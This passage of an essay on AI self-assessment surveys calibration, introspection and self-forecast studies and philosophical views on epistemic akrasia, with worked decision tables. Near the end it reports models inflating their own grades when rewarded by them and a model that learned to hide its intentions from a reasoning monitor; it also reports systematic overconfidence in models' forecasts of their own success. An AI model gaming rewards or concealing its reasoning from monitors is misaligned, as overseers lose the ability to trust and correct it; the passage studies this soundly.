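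| Source of the confidence | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number given along with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Number given in a second step | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The study is small. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, so one or two additional confident errors would have changed the scores noticeably.

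Agreement between repeated answers was the weakest signal because the models often repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three further answers repeated the original wrong answer. An agent that checked itself by answering again would have counted these errors among its most reliable answers.

A high AUROC does not mean that a model's stated confidence levels are accurate. A model that gave 40 per cent to every wrong answer and 45 per cent to every right one would score a perfect 1 while badly understating its accuracy. DeepSeek was similarly underconfident in the second step, where its average confidence was about 78 per cent although it got 91 per cent right. Someone relying on these figures would have expected 22 errors in 99 answers instead of nine, but could still have used them to decide which answers to check first.

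The confidence that models report also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words, or asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. The reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4 to 9 per cent of answers it moved from one side of 80 per cent to the other. Marking errors also made the models look overconfident. An automatic check had counted seven correct answers as wrong, for instance because a model gave a surname without the first name, and the models were usually sure of these answers.

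### What the answer leaves out

A model may contain more information about its errors than it can report. As a model processes text, it computes many numbers, called its activations, which researchers with access to the model can record. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the activations at the words that gave the answer. They compared the classifier with asking the model whether its answer was true.

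For Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small model, the classifier scored 0.85 on trivia questions. The model's own assessment scored 0.74 at best, and 0.66 under the usual method, which did not focus on the exact words of the answer. The gap was much wider on sentences designed to expose gender stereotypes, where the classifier scored 0.92 and the model's assessment scored 0.45 or less, slightly worse than chance. Orgad and colleagues also found questions on which the activations indicated the correct answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.

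The classifier learned from answers that somebody had already marked, so it combined the model's activations with an outside record, and its success does not show that the model knew about its errors. It also worked poorly on tasks that needed different skills from those it was trained on, as one would expect if the relation between activations and errors varies by task. The result does show that the activations contain information about whether answers are correct, which a better reporting method could use. However, Agolli (2026) notes in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that no study has yet measured a signal of whether a model's reasoning was sound, which is what higher-order evidence is about.

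If stated confidence reflects something real in the model, one would expect it to affect what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting ten models answer or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence c should therefore answer only if:

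c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, that is, c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

At a penalty of 10, answering requires a confidence of at least 91 per cent. The agent in the running case, with 70 per cent confidence, would expect to lose 2.3 points by answering. But the models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

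Wang and colleagues take this to show that models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. But the stated confidence was also inaccurate. On the hardest set of questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 47 percentage points for every model. When the researchers themselves applied the rule above to the models' stated confidence, every model's score improved, but all ten still lost points on average at high penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

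Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. Then they gave it the same questions but told it that it could abstain and that it was better to be safe than sorry. It abstained on 57 per cent of them, mostly those where its confidence had been low, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64 to 69 per cent.

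To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, they altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activations for confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. Abstentions fell from 67 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. The confidence that models stated in words also helped to predict their abstentions, even after allowing for the probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

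The two studies may not conflict. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to be careful or gave them an exact threshold, such as 80 per cent, whereas the models in the other study had to work out a threshold from a penalty. Even an exact threshold had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and kept the most effective one. So confidence can guide what a model does, but whether it does depends heavily on the instructions.

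### Forecasting one's own success

The statement in the running case covers a whole class of answers. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a forecast of how often it will succeed at a kind of task. Several groups have compared such forecasts with results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, although overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

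*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, each of which required changes to several files in a real software project. One copy of a model wrote a solution, then a second copy inspected it and estimated the probability that it worked. The table gives the averages as errors per 100 tasks.

| Model | Errors forecast | Errors made |
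|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 27 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 73 |

GPT-5.2-Codex in effect made the report in the running case, but its true error rate was more than twice what it forecast. Programming tasks can fail in many ways, so an error rate of 65 per cent doesn't make the model an anti-expert, though it would on yes-or-no questions. Still, a listener who accepted the forecast would have been 73 per cent confident in work that was right 35 per cent of the time. The forecasts wouldn't have helped her choose between the models either, because the model that forecast the fewest errors made the most.

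The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing failures from successes. AUROC scores for the inspecting copies ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Copies that saw only the task and the existing software, before anyone had attempted a solution, scored slightly higher, from 0.53 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracted the inspecting copy from how hard the task was. In one example, a copy estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the right setting would be hard to find, while another estimated 82 per cent after reading a solution that looked sensible but failed.

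Telling the inspecting copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell by about as much on the solutions that worked as on those that failed, so the instruction did not help the model tell the two apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more on the failures, but the difference was again too small to rule out chance.

Asking a different model was little help. Before any work had begun, the three models agreed in 87 per cent of cases about whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. Their errors about themselves were evidently similar, so anyone who treated three optimistic forecasts as independent evidence would have been badly misled.

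Overconfidence has persisted in later models. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' forecasts of their own success on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

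A model might do better if it could remember its past results. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for solving a programming task and costing a dollar for failing. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and let it see its earlier attempts and their outcomes. At the ninth contract, all the models still forecast success rates above 50 per cent. Some, including GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, nevertheless accepted far fewer contracts than at first and earned more. These models had become more cautious but hardly any better at telling which tasks they could solve. In this experiment the models' decisions were roughly what their forecasts justified, so most of the losses came from errors in their forecasts.

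A model may give an estimate of its own reliability that contradicts its record, even when it can see the whole record. An outsider can get a more accurate estimate by counting the failures.

### Reports on internal states

A model could state its error rate accurately without any access to its own workings, for example by repeating a test result from its training data. To test whether models can observe themselves, researchers have therefore asked them about facts that are not in any text.

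In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations in the middle of an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. According to Agolli, the best models succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials under the most favourable conditions. Ferrara (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern.

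If both figures are right, a report of something unusual is strong evidence of an injection, but silence is very weak evidence that there was none. Suppose an injection is as likely as not. The model stays silent in 80 per cent of cases with an injection and in all cases without one, so after a silence the probability of an injection falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If a model reported its own errors at these rates, its warnings would be useful, but the absence of a warning would add almost no reason to trust its answer.

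Ferrara tested eight smaller models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). He either altered part of a model's computation or only pretended to, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Over more than 11,000 paired trials, the answers distinguished real alterations from pretended ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 (0.5 is chance). Simple classifiers that read the activations of two of the models detected the alterations with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy, so the information was present in those models but their answers did not reflect it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer tended to be lower when there had been an alteration, with an AUROC of 0.647.

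These results don't refute Lindsey's, since he used larger models and a different kind of alteration. But they show how easily a model that always reports noticing something could mislead a listener. It would appear to detect every alteration, but its reports would give the listener no information, and only the pretended alterations can reveal this.

Another test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to various prompts, and trained other models on the same behaviour. Agolli reports that the models predicted themselves better than the others did, but only on simple tasks. Other researchers have found that this kind of apparent advantage can come from similarity, because a model also predicts closely related models well. A model could also predict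 its own answer perfectly without knowing whether the answer is right.

Asking about a state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with classifier readings of the same states from the models' activations. Readings taken before the question explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, even counting only the cases with a clear positive relationship. Readings taken after it explained about 14 per cent. The question shifted the activations by a large amount, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. Whether this applies to confidence is unknown, but an agent's report of its doubts may likewise describe the doubts it has after being asked about them rather than those it had while answering.

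### Whether the report has the right cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties one might want in a self-report: faithfulness, meaning that it matches the agent's behaviour, and groundedness, meaning that it arises from the same process as the behaviour it describes. A model that quotes its published test results gives a faithful report that is not grounded. If the model then got worse, the report would stay the same.

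The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had their own preferences, such as how heavily Gregor Samsa weighs noise and price when he buys a washing machine. The training examples showed which option the character preferred but never described the preferences themselves. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature.

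Part of the way through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions of its choices had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those choices. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe itself. A model can therefore acquire a skill well before it can report on it accurately. Two smaller models made good choices but never learned to describe them accurately. By the end of training, their descriptions tended to be the opposite of what they did, which made them something like anti-experts on themselves.

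The researchers then looked for grounding. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, only one of which described itself faithfully. In each model, they measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 would mean that exactly the same parts mattered to the same degree. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored much more of the performance on the other task in the faithful models than in the others. This is good evidence that the faithful models' reports and choices had a common cause.

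Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can tell the groups apart but can't establish that an individual model's reports are grounded. A model with a low score may even be giving correct reports by some unrelated route. The test also examined simple, artificial preferences rather than errors. A grounded report of an error rate would have to arise from whatever causes the agent's wrong answers, and no one has yet shown this for any model.

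### How training can fix the report

Training on examples makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same thousand conversations, in which the assistant always says that about 30 in 100 of its answers are wrong. In fact, one model is wrong 10 times in 100 and the other 40 times. Both will now tend to report 30, so a listener who knows this can't learn from the report how often either model is wrong. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone, and it could also happen if both models were trained on a lot of text about the failings of earlier models.

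A constant report is a warning sign, whatever produced it. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before attempting the programming tasks averaged 99 per cent, so they could hardly differ between easy tasks and hard ones. Qwen also gave the same answer every time it was asked whether anything had changed.

Training can also make reports more informative if the examples or rewards depend on whether the model was right. For instance, a developer can score each stated confidence with the Brier score. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time then gets the best average score by stating 70 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time by stating 90, so training leads their reports to reflect their different error rates. But the developer needs marked answers to do this, so the report depends on an outside record that the model may be unable to cite. The report can also become outdated, because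 the model will keep giving the old figure if later training improves its answers but not its reports, or if users ask harder questions than the developer did.

Training can also improve models' reports on their internal states. After Ferrara trained a model to report alterations to its activations, it classified all 200 test trials correctly, including kinds of alteration it had not encountered before. Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which component had handled a given word. He argues that ordinary training never gives a model feedback about such facts, so we should not expect accurate reports without that feedback. This may explain why so many models fail when they haven't been trained to make these reports, and it means that their failure doesn't prove that models can't learn to do so.

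Developers' own practice is hard to reconcile with these findings. According to Geiping, the welfare evaluations that developers publish with their models rely mainly on what the models say about themselves. Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic's 2026 assessments ask models to rate their own sentiment as a number, and that where Anthropic compared self-reports with an internal measure, it took the measure after asking the question. These assessments concern welfare, not accuracy, but they depend on the same assumption, that a number in a model's reply measures something that was there before anyone asked.

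### What a listener can make of "30 in 100"

If the agent in the running case is a language model, the figure is most useful when it comes from the model's confidence in individual answers to short factual questions. This confidence can rank answers very well by how likely they are to be correct, with AUROC scores above 0.9 in the small study of 2026. An eyewitness's immediate confidence is similarly useful. The number of errors it implies may still be too high or too low, so the listener should use confidence to decide which answers to check and estimate the error rate from a marked sample.

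Forecasts about long tasks deserve much less trust. In the studies of programming and computer work, forecasts of success were usually too high, in the worst case by 77 percentage points, and they often did little better than chance at identifying the failures. Kaddour and colleagues found one exception, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that assessed a task three-quarters of the way through gave it a 17 per cent chance of success on average, when the true rate was 27 per cent. But forecasts made before or after the work were generally too optimistic, so a model that forecasts 30 failures in 100 such tasks will probably fail more often than that.

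A general remark such as "I often make mistakes" should barely change a listener's estimate of the speaker's reliability if only training or modesty prompted it. A model's claim to have examined its own reasoning and found it in order should also have little effect, because the best models in Lindsey's experiments missed most of the concepts he planted in them. An admission of a particular fault is more promising, since those models seldom reported a planted concept when there was none. But the experiments did not test whether models can detect their own mistakes, so the listener still has to check whether the fault is real.

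## Withdrawing, keeping or verifying a conclusion the agent doubts

An agent that has lowered its confidence in "yes" to 70 per cent still has to decide whether to go on believing it. Suppose the agent counts a question as settled only when it is at least 90 per cent sure of the answer. It was that sure before it considered its errors, but now it judges that its reasoning does not justify believing "yes". If it keeps the belief anyway, it shows epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging that one's evidence does not justify the belief. This is usually compared to weakness of will. *Rational Epistemic Akrasia*, by Coates, mentions the dieter who knows he should refuse dessert but orders the cheesecake.

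Many philosophers think akrasia is always irrational, but a ban on it would not settle what the agent should do. As Agolli points out, she could comply by dropping either the belief or the judgement that the belief is unjustified. Skipper notes in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence* that if akrasia is always irrational, and one should always believe what one's evidence supports, then, controversially, evidence can't support certain false beliefs about what it supports. Otherwise, someone could have good evidence for a claim and good but misleading evidence that she should not believe it, and following all her evidence would make her akratic.

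### Giving up the belief

Richard Feldman, Christensen and Sophie Horowitz hold that the agent should give up the belief. One argument is that an agent who kept it would speak and act in ways that make little sense. In Whiting's example, an assistant tells a detective that it is irrational to believe the butler innocent. If the detective accepts this but keeps his belief, he could say, "The butler is innocent, but it is irrational for me to believe that he is." This sounds much like "It's raining, but I believe it isn't". He would also decide to release the butler because he thinks him innocent, and advise his colleagues to stop the release because he thinks that belief irrational.

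Horowitz objects that an akratic agent could explain away every warning. If it believes that the answer is "yes" but that its evidence doesn't support "yes", it can infer that its evidence is misleading this time. If it did this for all 100 of its answers, it would be bootstrapping, and the warnings would have no effect on the 30 wrong ones.

This position has difficulty explaining how a warning about the agent's reasoning can count against believing something the agent's evidence supports. One suggestion is that the warning is a reason against being in a certain state of mind. Whiting compares such reasons with reasons for fearing a dog. That the dog is rabid is a reason to fear it. If fear would make one's hands shake and attract the dog's attention, that is a reason not to be afraid, but nobody can stop being afraid for that reason, and it is unclear how to weigh that reason against the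 rabies.

This difficulty seems smaller when the warning includes an error rate. If 30 in 100 such answers are wrong, that bears on how likely "yes" is to be true, given that the agent concluded it. But the agent must still set aside evidence that may entail its answer, and Christensen accepts that this is a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, faces a dilemma because to be rational she must both believe what her readings entail and take account of the altitude, and she can't do both. He thinks lowering her confidence is still the best response.

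### Rejecting the doubt

Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies also think that akrasia is irrational, but they conclude that if the original reasoning was sound, a fully rational agent would keep the belief and reject the doubt. Philosophers call such views steadfast. They also call Titelbaum's a right-reasons view, because on his account the agent should follow its original reasons if they were good.

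Titelbaum argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Suppose rationality requires Aisha to believe she has enough fuel, but she could rationally think it forbids that belief. She could then rationally hold the belief while thinking it irrational, which is akrasia. If akrasia is never rational, her mistake about rationality can't be rational either. She may still be rationally unsure which situation she is in, for instance if she can't remember what a gauge showed.

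But Aisha has evidence that she has reasoned badly, and Titelbaum has to explain why it doesn't justify her doubt. One explanation is that anyone can work out by reflection alone what rationality requires, and so always has good enough grounds to reject misleading evidence about it. Whiting questions whether fallible people always have such grounds, and whether they would always outweigh an expert's word. Smithies restricts his claim to ideal thinkers, who on his account always know what their evidence supports. An ordinary pilot can't track this reliably, and he thinks the best she can do is be akratic.

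Clayton Littlejohn defends rejecting the doubt by comparing beliefs with moral decisions. If Carlos knows that Maria needs help, he shows indifference to her wellbeing whether he decides not to help her or decides that he has no duty to help. Likewise, someone with good evidence for a claim shows indifference to the truth if she concludes that she must not believe it. Whiting replies that ignoring good evidence that one's belief is irrational also seems to show indifference to the truth.

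Critics usually complain that steadfast views permit dogmatism, though Thomas Kelly denies that dogmatism in such cases is always irrational. A more practical problem is that the agent can't apply the advice only where its reasoning was sound. Suppose 70 of its 100 answers came from sound reasoning and 30 from mistakes. It would do very well to reject the doubt in only those 70 cases, but the other 30 seem sound to it too, so if it tried to follow the advice, it would probably keep all 100.

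### Accepting akrasia

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson think akrasia can be rational. On their view, known as level-splitting, one's belief about a question and one's belief about one's reasoning should each depend on the evidence about that subject. When a warning is misleading, the two beliefs may conflict even though good evidence supports each.

Coates gives the example of Watson, an apprentice of the master detective Holmes. Watson studies a crime scene, reasons well and concludes that the butler is guilty. Holmes comments only on the quality of Watson's reasoning, and may criticise it even when he agrees with the conclusion. Holmes is rarely wrong about such things, but this time he mistakenly tells Watson that his conclusion is irrational. Watson can find no flaw in his reasoning, but in the past Holmes has always been able to point one out. Coates thinks that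 Watson is rational to accept Holmes's criticism and also rational to go on believing that the butler did it.

The main argument for this is that Holmes's remark can't be what makes Watson's belief irrational. If the remark is true, the belief was already irrational because of an earlier mistake, so only a false remark could defeat it. But Watson could never see a false remark as a defeater, because he would have to think, "Holmes is wrong about my belief, but his saying this makes it irrational anyway." Coates holds that nothing is a defeater if the people who encounter it could never rationally regard it as one.

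This argument is less convincing if Watson is unsure whether Holmes is right. Watson can then reason that his own grounds were good if Holmes is wrong and poor if Holmes is right. Since he can't tell which, he can conclude that he should be less confident than before, without deciding whether Holmes's remark is true.

Coates also considers a bet that pays Watson $5 if the butler is guilty and costs him $10 if not, which is worth taking only if guilt is more than two-thirds likely. Taking this bet after hearing from Holmes would seem foolish. Coates says that it may be a good policy to refuse bets on beliefs one considers irrational, and even to abandon such beliefs, although this will sometimes mean missing a good bet or giving up a rational belief. In practice, then, he is closer than he first appears to those who would have Watson give up the belief. But the policy is worthwhile only if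 the conclusions Holmes criticises are false fairly often, and a calibrationist would say that Watson's confidence should reflect this too.

Philosophers disagree about whether akrasia is irrational in itself. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen argues that it isn't, and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for some other reason. John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio find the case for banning akrasia "surprisingly weak" in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021). The more recent *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* defends the ban, arguing that critics of akrasia have relied too much on its odd effects on speech and action, and that the connection between justification and truth better explains why it is irrational.

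### A justified belief and a bad disposition

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio replies to the charge that level-splitting excuses dogmatism. Her example is Lobelia, who is working through old forensic cases in a mountain hut. Lobelia examines the evidence in one case competently and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine then tells her that she has hypoxia and has probably reasoned badly. The friend is mistaken, and although Lobelia does not know this, she keeps her belief.

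Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it, and might even learn that the warning was misleading by reasoning that hypoxia would probably have led her to a false conclusion. Horowitz objects to this kind of inference. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that it could give Lobelia knowledge, but says that Lobelia is still open to criticism because keeping her belief shows a bad disposition.

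A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a disposition by how well it does in the normal situations where it operates, compared with other dispositions the person could feasibly have. Lobelia's stubbornness served her well this time, but it would also make her keep bad conclusions when the warnings were accurate. It would be better to keep a belief only when the warning was misleading, but people can't reliably tell which warnings are misleading, just as they can't tell which journeys will end in a crash and wear seat belts only on those. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that the best feasible response to warnings like Lobelia's is to suspend judgement.

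This reply explains what is wrong with Lobelia without denying that she knows who did it. But for an agent deciding what to do, the verdict on dispositions, which depends on the error rate, matters more than the verdict on knowledge. Suppose keeping a true belief scores 1, keeping a false one −1, and suspending judgement 0. If the agent in the running case kept all 100 answers, it would score 70 − 30 = 40, whereas suspending judgement on all of them would score 0. Suspending would be better only if a false belief were more than 2.3 times as bad as a true one is good. So this agent can reasonably go on treating "yes" as the more likely answer, although it shouldn't stay 90 per cent sure of it.

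### An agent that can tell which warnings to ignore

Agolli accepts that giving up the belief is the best policy for an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, but argues that some AI agents might be able to tell them apart. In his example, an agent concludes by sound reasoning that a software library has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without finding any particular mistake. The warning is misleading, but it is accepted by what Agolli calls the agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified.

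A designer could make the agent withdraw every conclusion its self-assessment rejects, a rule Agolli calls the veto. He argues that the veto could make the agent worse. Experiments on language models suggest that a system may hold information about its errors that it doesn't report. The process that decides which conclusions to keep might therefore respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't use.

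To show what difference the signal could make, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions, each of which has triggered a warning. The warnings are accurate in 900 cases, so the other 100 conclusions are well-founded (produced by sound reasoning). The signal is present for 95 per cent of the well-founded conclusions and 5 per cent of the others. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping any other scores −1, and giving one up scores 0.

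| Response to warnings | Well-founded conclusions kept | Others kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |

Without the signal, the agent does best to give up every conclusion. With the signal, it does better to keep 140 of them, of which about 68 per cent are well-founded. It doesn't need the perfect discrimination that Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people lack, but it needs a very good signal. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, v the value of keeping one of these, and w the cost of keeping any other. Following the signal beats giving everything up only if:

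(how often the signal is present in well-founded cases) / (how often it is present in the others) > (1 − π)w / (πv)

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 and the signal's ratio is 95/5 = 19. A signal present in 90 per cent of well-founded cases and 10 per cent of the others would have a ratio of 9, and following it would score 90 − 90 = 0. If keeping a bad conclusion lost three times as many points as keeping a good one gained, following even the first signal would score 95 − 135 = −40, so the agent should give up every conclusion.

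### Why a reliable self-assessment can be wrong when it disagrees

So far the self-assessment has been based only on the evaluator's record. Agolli next adds information from outside that record, the result of a fallible check of the disputed inference. The table shows how the 1,000 conclusions divide.

| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
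| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is based only on the result of the check. It approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable result, 40 of which are well-founded, and rejects the other 940, 880 of which are not well-founded. It is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, which seems good enough to justify a veto.

The veto makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that fails the self-assessment. This happens in the 101 cases where the signal is present and the check is unfavourable. The conclusion is well-founded in 57 of these cases and bad in the other 44. A veto would remove all 101 conclusions, so the score would fall by 13, from 50 to 37.

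The self-assessment does so much worse in these cases because of how they are selected. A conclusion is among the 101 only if the signal is present, and the signal is 19 times as common for well-founded conclusions as for others. Of the self-assessment's 80 errors, 57 are in this group, which contains about a tenth of the cases. Its good record comes mostly from the 836 bad conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway.

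The agent couldn't defend itself in this way, because it can't consult the signal and doesn't know how often the conclusions it keeps are well-founded. A designer could find this out by having someone check a sample, then add the results to the self-assessment. With the information that 56 per cent of the disputed conclusions are well-founded, the self-assessment would no longer reject them. Agolli notes that this isn't bootstrapping, because somebody has compared the conclusions with the facts.

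In other agents, the self-assessment may be right. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, so the self-assessment is right to reject the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The conflict looks the same as the one in the software case. Agolli also compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the self-assessment rejects all 1,000, and the agent keeps 140. If 95 of those 140 are well-founded, letting the self-assessment veto conclusions lowers the score from 50 to 0. If only 45 are, it raises the score from −50 to 0. A rule based only on how often the agent and its self-assessment disagree could not distinguish the two groups.

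Rewarding the agent when its conclusions and its self-assessments agree has the same weakness. The agent might learn to give up bad conclusions, but it might also learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

### When to pay for a check

The self-assessment's objections can still be useful, because an agent can keep a conclusion and have it checked before reporting it. Suppose a check costs 0.2 and always reveals whether a conclusion is well-founded. A well-founded report scores 1 and any other scores −1. If a conclusion has probability q of being well-founded, the options have these expected scores:

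- Reporting it unchecked: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- Checking it, and reporting it only if it passes: q − 0.2
- Withholding it: 0

Checking is best when q is between 0.2 and 0.8, as it is for the disputed conclusions, where q is about 0.56. Checking all 101 of them earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, whereas reporting them unchecked earns 13. The 39 conclusions that the agent keeps and that pass the self-assessment are almost certainly well-founded, so they earn 37 points unchecked and only 30.2 if checked. The conclusions without the signal are so rarely well-founded that checking them loses more points than it gains.

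The agent's reports score 73.8 when it checks only the disputed conclusions. They would score 67 if it checked all 140 conclusions that it keeps, and 50 if it checked none. Its doubts therefore help it improve its reports, even though it would do badly to use them to decide which conclusions to give up.

The agent in the running case should also check. If "yes" is 70 per cent likely to be right, its expected score is 0.4 if the agent reports it unchecked and 0.5 if the agent verifies it first, with 0.2 deducted for the check. If the check deducted more than 0.3, reporting the answer unchecked would be better. But if a wrong report were five times as bad as a right one is good, an unchecked report would have an expected score of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. The agent should then check if the deduction is at most 0.7, and otherwise withhold the answer. All this assumes that the check is never wrong, but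 a second look using the doubted faculty could be.

### Whether any system fits the example

Agolli concedes that nobody has shown that any current system works like the agent in his example. The example depends on a signal that the agent's reasoning is sound, and no study has yet measured such a signal. A signal that the answer is correct is no substitute, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the truth and sound reasoning from misleading information can lead to a false conclusion. Nor has anyone shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides which conclusions a system keeps after a credible warning, while being unavailable to the system's self-assessment. Agolli also chose the scores, the penalty for checking and the division of the cases himself.

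A realistic signal might well be too weak. The classifier that Orgad and colleagues trained to detect wrong answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.85. A yes-or-no signal would have the same AUROC if it were present in 85 per cent of well-founded cases and 15 per cent of the others. An agent that followed it in Agolli's example would score 85 − 135 = −50, worse than if it gave up every conclusion. A classifier gives a graded score, so a stricter cut-off might do better, but someone would have to test this on conclusions that had triggered warnings.

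The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, which Agolli describes. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and this measure predicted whether the model would change its answer when it received contrary advice. Below a certain level of confidence, the model changed its answer very readily, and above that level it abruptly became much less likely to do so. So something inside the model does seem to affect which answers it keeps. The researchers also found that a model became more confident when it could see its earlier answer, even though seeing an answer is no evidence that it is right.

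Agolli proposes a more direct test. Researchers could change the signal while leaving the warning the same, and see whether the agent changes which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses itself. They could then vary the evaluator's record and see whether the reverse happens when the signal is strong.

### Models that review their own answers

A simpler form of self-correction is to ask a model to review its answer and change it if necessary. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues tested this without outside feedback. According to Agolli, the models changed correct answers into incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Other studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. The models in these experiments are now several generations old.

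Reviews can contain information and still produce such a result. Suppose the agent in the running case reviews its 100 answers and changes 40 per cent of the wrong ones but only 20 per cent of the right ones. It will correct 12 mistakes and spoil 14 right answers, leaving it with 68 right instead of 70. It gains only if it is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. An agent that was right 95 times in 100 would have to be more than 19 times as likely, so reviews of the same quality do more harm to a more accurate agent.

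The same reviews would help if the agent flagged those answers instead of changing them. It would flag 26 answers, of which 12 (46 per cent) would be wrong, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. An outsider who checked only the flagged answers could correct those 12 mistakes and raise the number of right answers to 82.

Later work has found more problems with using models to judge themselves. The inspecting copies in the 2026 study by Kaddour and colleagues could hardly tell failures from successes. Agolli cites a 2025 paper by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues in which models acting as evaluators favoured their own outputs, which did harm when they had made mistakes in producing them.

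Training can make self-assessment worse. David Africa and Hans Ting (2025) found that when a model's own grades determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and after prolonged training its performance suddenly collapsed. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide its intentions from the monitor. None of these studies trained a model to make its beliefs agree with its self-assessments, but they suggest that a model rewarded for doing so might stop expressing doubts while making just as many mistakes.

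## When the rule for discounting is itself in doubt

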